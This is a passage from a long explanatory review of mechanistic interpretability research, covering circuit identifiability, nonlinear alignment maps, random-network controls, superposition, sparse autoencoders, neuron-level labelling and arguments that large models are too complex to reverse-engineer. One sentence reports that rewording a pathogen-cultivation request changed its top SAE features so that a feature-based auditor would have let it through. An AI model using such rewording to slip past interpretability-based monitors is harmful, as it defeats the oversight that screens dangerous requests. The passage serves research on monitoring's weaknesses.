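Jonas and Kording attribute part of the failure to the behaviours they studied. Starting a game involves many functions at once, and they suggest that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers who study language models can often isolate a function in this way, as Wang and colleagues did with prompts that differed only in the names. Jonas and Kording also think that testing a proposed structure would be fairly easy, and that knowing what to propose is harder. Interchange interventions help researchers test a proposed algorithm, but researchers still have to come up with it themselves.

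### When many explanations fit

A good test should also reject wrong explanations. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence allows only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

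They first looked for circuits that gave all the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, in 159 ways altogether. Most of these explanations conflict, because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

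The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers had to leave out the larger circuits. The problem shrank when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so their mechanisms might be easier to identify, but nobody can list all the circuits in a language model to check. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

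These counts partly reflect a lenient standard. A circuit qualified if it gave the right answers on its own, so it had to be faithful but not complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A alone, B alone, and A and B together are all perfectly faithful circuits. Choosing the smallest still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1 while the circuit containing only B outputs 0, which rules that circuit out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, so only the circuit with both components remains.

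If one of the candidates is exactly right, extra interventions can only narrow the choice. But in a large network, a backup may become active only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal it. The example also does not resolve the problem of the 159 matches, which had already passed every interchange intervention in the test.

### When any algorithm fits

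To carry out an interchange intervention, a researcher must decide where in the network each variable of the algorithm is. It could be in particular neurons or in a direction that combines many neurons. In general, an alignment map re-expresses a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. The researcher swaps some of these numbers between runs, then reverses the map to recover ordinary activations. Most researchers use linear maps that only rotate or reflect the activation space, because they expect features to be directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps.

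Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The proof covers swaps between runs on real inputs and has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
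3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second assumption means that the input can be determined from the activations. A complicated enough map can therefore work like a lookup table, assigning each activation the value that the algorithm's variable would have for the input that produced it. The third assumption guarantees that, after a swap, some activation produces the output the algorithm requires, and the reversed map can supply that activation. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable, although they are only approximately true of real models, whose numbers have limited precision.

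They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. For the "Mary" and "John" task and the algorithm based on the order of the names, they trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even when the models' weights were random, so a perfect score does not show that a model uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task. With linear maps, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect score only after training finished, and the score rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

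There is evidence that models represent some things nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix that models use for numbers as an example. Allowing only linear maps would be simplest, but a researcher could then miss a real mechanism, or could find one that does not exist if any map were allowed. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to limit which maps to allow.

Testing on new inputs helps more. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in training. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable for their order. This doesn't contradict the proof, which shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

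### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance and, as was common at the time, had not corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from AI research. Probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

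*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If three of 100 random networks score as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means a network without the trained weights would rarely score that well.

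The control makes a large difference to some familiar results. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised BERTs. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so finding it with a probe doesn't show that the model computed it.

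In a test of whether a small Pythia model represents geography, the token vectors alone predicted the coordinates of places fairly well, with an R² of about 0.45 (1 would be perfect). Passing the vectors through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the finding that the model represents geography still holds, but the trained layers add less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

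Random controls would also have exposed Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores, since the random models did just as well. They can't choose between several explanations that all fit the trained network and not the random ones. For this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state three things in advance: which questions an explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how they will measure its errors. The error of an explanation e is then

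L(e) = E[D(network's answer, e's answer)]

where D measures the disagreement on one question and E is the average over all the questions. If several explanations have the same lowest error, researchers should report all of them. Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, and Barez and colleagues note other recent calls for claims in this field to be falsifiable and reproducible. The compact proofs for small networks set a stricter standard, but nobody has applied them to a language model.

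### Whether there has to be one right explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. On this view, there is a fact about which algorithm a network uses, and an explanation that gives the right answers could still be wrong. Méloux and colleagues show that common tests often cannot distinguish the true explanation from false ones, even in a network with a handful of neurons, but this does not refute the view that a true one exists.

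One could also give up the demand for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. If someone only wants to predict and control a network, two explanations that work equally well for that are equally good.

This is reasonable when the explanations agree on every input that matters, but explanations that fit all the evidence so far can still make different predictions for new inputs, just as language models with the same loss can continue an ungrammatical string differently. Those differences are crucial for anyone who wants to know how a model will generalise. One way to choose between the explanations is to run the model on an input where they disagree.

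The form an explanation should take also depends on its purpose. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) imagines a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain to see urgently by adding up points for a few test results. A nurse can see exactly how changing one result would change the decision, whereas a chatbot can give fluent reasons for the same decision without specifying what would change it. Pafla and colleagues doubt that looking inside the model would help the staff, because features and circuits are simplified stand-ins that often contain the researcher's own concepts, which people may mistake for the model's. Interventions and random controls can catch some of these mistakes, but even an accurate circuit might not help the nurse.

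### From mechanisms to understanding

Some philosophers use mechanistic findings to argue about whether language models understand anything. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defines understanding as grasping connections and distinguishes three kinds. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It has understanding of the state of the world if it connects facts about things and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it has a general rule that unifies many facts. The network that learned modular addition is an example of this last kind, because it replaced memorised answers with a rule.

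Their evidence for conceptual understanding includes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and responds most strongly only when the bridge is present. A feature could respond this way without affecting the model's output, so the researchers who found this one also tested its effects. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature influences what the model says, but doesn't show the steps by which it does so.

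Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the findings make it hard to argue that language models only match superficial patterns. They do not conclude that models understand things as people do, because a model can use general rules, memorised facts and crude heuristics side by side. So a researcher who finds a general rule in a model still has to check whether the model relies on it for a particular answer.

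## What to take a model apart into: neurons, learned features or weights

Wang, Variengien and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 chooses between "Mary" and "John" covers the attention heads but not the MLPs. MLPs are harder to describe partly because nobody knows in advance which parts to divide them into. The parts could be single neurons, directions that combine many neurons, or pieces of the weight matrices, and the same layer can look complicated when divided one way and simple when divided another.

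Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "cat" and "car". If a cat produces the activation (1, 0) and a car produces (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. If we rotate both directions 45° clockwise, a cat produces (0.71, −0.71) and a car produces (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now responds equally to cats and cars, so it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Someone studying the layer neuron by neuron would find this confusing, but the two directions are still perpendicular, so a dot product with either one recovers that feature exactly.

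### More features than dimensions

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions. No choice of directions can fully separate the features in that case. The cat and car layer has polysemantic neurons but no superposition, because it has two features in two dimensions.

With three features in two dimensions, the best arrangement spaces the directions 120° apart: φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each feature interferes with the others. If a feature is either absent or present with a strength of 1, the network reads these values:

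| Features present | Activation h | φ₁ · h | φ₂ · h | φ₃ · h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the interference in the first row. In the second row, both features appear at half strength, and in the third they cancel out.

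Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each one is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the expected squared error over all three is about 0.004. Giving two features a dimension each and ignoring the third would produce an error of 0.05, over ten times as much. If each is present half the time, superposition is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5 for ignoring one feature.

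Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such arrangements. Their networks squeezed a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tried to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. A network with five features and two dimensions represented only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. The change from ignoring a feature to representing it in superposition was abrupt. In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features also formed triangles and tetrahedra.

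A language model has many more dimensions than the toy networks. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of the small GPT-2 typically have a dot product of about 0.04, so a great many features could fit with little interference between any two. The toy networks make superposition a plausible explanation of polysemantic neurons in language models, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks.

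### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a model's features are in superposition, researchers first have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of auxiliary network that OpenAI researchers used to find the toxic persona feature, rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The first line computes how strongly each of the n dictionary features is active, and the second adds up their directions d in those proportions. There are usually many times more features than numbers in h. Researchers record activations from the language model and train the autoencoder to minimise

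loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making every f smaller and every d longer. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations. A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading texts that activate it.

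In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

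An SAE describes what the model represents at one point, but not how an MLP gets from its input to its output. A transcoder imitates that step. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input x and learns to produce the MLP's output:

b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ ≈ MLP(x)

Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how its features affect later ones. Lindsey and colleagues built their attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku this way, so the graphs describe a simplified copy of the model. Such a copy makes errors, which researchers can correct separately for each prompt. Ladner and Althoff object that these corrections partly defeat the purpose, which was to find the mechanism the model uses in general.

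### Faults in the learned features

Lucius Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with the output of one of the best SAEs then available usually left a model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made this damage look small by reporting the rise in loss on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the loss takes far more computing power when it is already low. Leo Gao, who has trained SAEs on GPT-4, basically agreed in a reply. Neel Nanda also agreed, but added that it is hard to convert a loss into an amount of computing power. The estimate is two years old, but it covers only one layer, and a circuit needs SAEs at several.

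The features also depend on choices the researcher makes, such as the size of the dictionary, and no size is clearly the right one. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature from a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a less obvious fault, in which a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S failed to activate on some of them because features for those particular words had absorbed its role. The penalty on activations encourages this. Suppose the model's activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the first letter and one for the word itself. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, giving a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing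 halfway between them can reproduce the sum just as accurately with an activation of 1.41, giving a penalty of 1.41λ. The "begins with S" feature then stays inactive on "short", so anyone relying on its label would be wrong about that word.

The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend on the random numbers that training starts from, even with the same settings and data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. So an SAE's dictionary of features is at best one of many possible samples of what the model represents.

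In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff tested whether features stay the same when a sentence keeps its meaning. They replaced one word with a synonym, or had a language model rephrase the whole sentence, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. These are some of their averages over all layers:

| Model and method | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
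|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.13 means four or five did. In one example, a small change in the wording of a request about cultivating a pathogen changed its most active features to ones related to workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those features would have let the request through.

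Some of this instability may come from the model. Ladner and Althoff report that the model's predicted next token changed on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and in those cases an accurate description should change too. They also retrained the GPT-2 SAE to stay accurate on every input close to a given sentence. This cut the largest error they could not rule out by about 90%, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features under a paraphrase. They think the remaining instability comes mainly from GPT-2. The comparison shows that the features active on one sentence are a poor guide to those active on a paraphrase, but it does not show how much of the change came from the dictionary.

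All these methods assume that features are directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. If a vector's direction always stood for one concept and its length for the concept's strength, neither result should be possible. Hewitt searched for these vectors, so they need not resemble anything the model normally produces, and he grants that linear probes and steering often work well. His results are a reason to test whether each direction has one meaning instead of assuming it.

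### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because most neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. An automated project at OpenAI the same year found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), first released by the research organisation Transluce in November 2025, was among the first papers to challenge this view with current models. It showed that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of SAE features. Neuron circuits also need no second network, so they avoid its copying error. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. When the team repeated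 the test with Dallas and Austin, they found small groups of neurons that handled the step from a city to its state.

Neurons in most current models differ slightly from those in GPT-2. Each one has two input vectors, g and k, and its activation is

m = SiLU(g · x) × (k · x)

where SiLU is a smooth function that almost removes negative values. Since k · x can have either sign, the neuron can add its output vector or subtract it. The two signs often have different uses, so researchers describe each neuron as having two poles and label them separately.

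In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the best-known polysemantic neurons while at OpenAI, but he now thinks researchers misread them. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, apparently because both contain a V shape.

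Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role spreads to related things during training. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, at sizes differing by a factor of 300. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer, but now 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, and did not combine unrelated categories. This is evidence against superposition as the explanation for that network's hard-to-interpret neurons, though an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language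 model does.

The 90% figure comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, and it depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the figure changes with how many weak activations are counted. Cammarata says the figure is only a rough guide.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported more careful measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Kimi K3, has experts in its layers. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced what makes each neuron fire and how later components use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one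 neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model guessed the neuron's activation on each token from the description. Putting these guesses in place of the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.
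- A model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. The third is more impressive, because the description must hold for inputs that nobody used to write it. All three results are best for strong activations, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

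*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines neurons' outputs as well as what activates them, using the J-lens to read each neuron's output vector as a list of words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on seemingly unrelated text about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, either as part of the tool's name, John the Ripper, or as the name of the Gospel's author. An automated description of the neuron's inputs had not mentioned the name.

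Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still contribute different things on different occasions, which would make it harder to label. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. In practical tests, selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

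### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In November 2026, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the four families of dense models, which have no experts, they found:

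| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to predict a token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for one token rose 20-fold. The percentage can therefore make larger models look simpler, even though a person would have more neurons to read through for each prediction.

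The group also questioned the 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues had kept. That figure excludes a shared expert that processes every token. Including it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together. In two other models with experts, neurons looked selective largely because the model had sorted the tokens before sending them to each expert. Grouping the tokens with a standard statistical method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the sorting depends much less on the token itself.

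These counts are for keeping nearly all of a model's ability to predict text. A single behaviour may need far fewer neurons; about a hundred control verb agreement, for example. The counts don't measure whether the neurons are hard to label, and the group had yet to test its 90% estimate. But by these counts, a large model would have too many neurons to read one at a time, even if they were clean.

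### What a label leaves out

Other critics accept that many neurons have readable labels but doubt that this explains much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports several of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the field's outlook.

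Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labelling a part is different from understanding what the parts do together. For example, each transistor in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied is a simple switch, but knowing this would not reveal how the chip reads and executes instructions. In language models, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the neurons important for arithmetic to simple patterns, but researchers still disagreed afterwards about how the models add.

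testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, judges the neuron work by the original aims of the field, which included explaining unexpected behaviour and anticipating it in new situations. Labels come from the texts that researchers happen to examine, and an earlier study of the language model BERT had found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. A label that works on ordinary text could therefore fail on exactly the unusual prompts where people most need it.

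Cammarata agrees that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. His main reply to the pessimists is that, if neurons are usable parts, AI agents can run many experiments directly on the model without first training a dictionary and worrying about whether it is accurate. Tigges and colleagues have shown that agents can do this for single neurons, but showing that they can do it for a complicated behaviour is a much larger task.

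### Superposition between layers

A model could have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a well-trained model working near its full capacity uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more. The small GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers, which all write into the same 768 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saved.

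On this view, researchers could read what each neuron does but would still have trouble reading the connections between neurons. If a neuron writes the vector v and a later neuron reads the direction k, the strength of their connection is k · v. Two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small have about 9.4 million such pairs. All their connections pass through the same 768 dimensions, so training cannot set each one independently, and many unrelated neurons end up connected by accident. The −0.5 between any two of the three features in two dimensions is a connection of this kind.

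Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that learned features would have the same problem even with a perfect dictionary. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had seen many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens, and it would be a mistake to read these connections as part of a mechanism. To learn how to recognise them, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it changed the output and whether it helped or harmed the predictions. In an earlier, simpler network, a connection's effect on the loss had predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the network was trained to implement. If this worked in large models, researchers could remove the accidental connections and study a much simpler network.

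### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights themselves. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

Wx = (a₁ · x)b₁ + (a₂ · x)b₂ + … + (aₙ · x)bₙ

Each part reads one direction, a, and writes another, b, just like the smallest adapter that produced emergent misalignment. There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the method looks for one in which each input needs only a few of the parts:

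1. Train the parts so that they add up to the original matrix.
2. Train a small network to give every part an importance between 0 and 1 for each input.
3. Multiply each part by a random number between its importance and 1, then run the model. Penalise any change in its output.
4. Also penalise the total importance, so that the method marks as few parts as possible as important.

A part with an importance of 0 can be removed fully, partly or not at all without affecting the answer. This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts once, because it also detects parts that cancel each other when both are present. The method can handle superposition because it allows more parts than dimensions. On small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, it recovered a separate part for each feature.

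Since the parts add up to the real weights, the method leaves no unexplained remainder, as an SAE does. However, it depends on a second trained network to decide which parts matter, and training may not find the same parts every time. The 2025 experiments used only very small networks. In 2026, Goodfire applied a later version, VPD, to a language model. Linsefors cites the result as further evidence against superposition in MLPs, because VPD found fewer active parts than there were neurons. If each neuron had many unrelated functions, one would expect more parts than neurons. The count could also be low because VPD missed functions that the model rarely uses.

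### Training a model that is easier to take apart

A developer could avoid much of the difficulty by training a model with few connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so there is little opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

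They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code and removed as many components as possible while keeping the loss on each task low. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on general text. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP used one neuron to detect any quotation mark and another to tell single marks from double ones. A later attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The whole circuit had 12 components and 9 connections.

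Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Kimi K3 has trillions. Even when a sparse model's circuit is clear, an ordinary model may solve the task differently. To connect the two, the researchers trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, using small networks to translate the activations of each into those of the other. In early tests, changing a feature in the sparse model and translating the result back changed the dense model's behaviour in the expected direction.

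## The case that the mechanisms are too complex

OpenAI's sparse models are easier to reverse-engineer, but people use ordinary models, which are far larger and not designed to be readable. Critics doubt that anyone can reverse-engineer these. They may mean that it is impossible in principle, that it is infeasible with current methods and labour, or that it is unnecessary because people can get what they want from a model without it. These claims need different evidence. A job that would take a thousand people a century is infeasible but not impossible, and it might still be worth doing.

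### Too much to describe

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the best-known argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's ability rests on a vast store of facts and special cases.
2. Most of these do not follow from anything simpler, so a faithful description has to include them.
3. People can only grasp a short description.
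4. So no description of a large model is both faithful and graspable.

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that an explanation of less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph, could capture what the model does. If it could, they add, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. An explanation that left out the special cases would often miss the risks, because these often lie in unusual situations.

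Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, had made a similar argument by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go. Go books contain useful rules, but however many a player learns, the rules still missing make a large difference. Much of what people know about the world is like this too. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns and children often hold them, but no general principle implies either fact.

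One can estimate how much a model could store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no pattern to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. They then calculated

bits memorised = bits in the dataset − bits needed to write out the dataset with the model's help

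The better the model predicts the strings, the fewer extra bits are needed. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. At the same rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

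As plain text, this is about 600 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need 19 years to finish.

The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters and measures capacity to store meaningless strings, not the number of facts a model has learned. Morris and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for transformers trained on random labels. But even the lowest figure gives 0.8 gigabytes of text, which would take four years to read.

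The same figures show that a model cannot just store its training text. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times the model's estimated capacity. Such a model has to use the same weights for many texts. In their experiments on real text, models began to do better on new text once the dataset exceeded the models' capacity. Beckmann and Queloz add that a network's measured complexity usually falls during grokking, when the network goes from memorising answers to using a rule. So training does compress, though the result could still be far too long for anyone to grasp.

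A better answer to the argument is to distinguish facts from operations. The program that searches a telephone directory may be a page long even if the directory has millions of entries. Someone who has read the program understands how it finds a number without being able to recite any of the entries. Factual recall in GPT-2 looks somewhat like this, since the same three steps worked for many different subjects. If the rest of a model were similar, a full account could consist of a short description of the operations and an enormous lookup table of facts. Developers would not necessarily have been able to build a much smaller model, because the operations are useless without the facts.

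The comparison works less well for Go. A strong player's judgement of a position does not seem to divide into a table of facts and a short procedure for using it, and the special cases may be part of the procedure. Language models' heuristics for arithmetic suggest that special cases can be part of the procedure even when a short general rule exists. Nobody has measured how much of a language model resembles the directory and how much resembles Go. The argument makes it very unlikely that one person will ever hold a complete description of a large model in their head. But the same is true of large computer programs, which engineers understand a part at a time, so the argument doesn't establish that the parts of a model are beyond understanding.

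Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand trained networks. They suggest that a good description would let a programmer write a powerful network directly, without training it. Until then, they would rather explain the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, which fit in under 100 lines of code. This would explain how a model came about but not what that particular model learned, since the small transformers differed in how often they kept the counting rule even though they all came from the same code.

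### Searching for circuits

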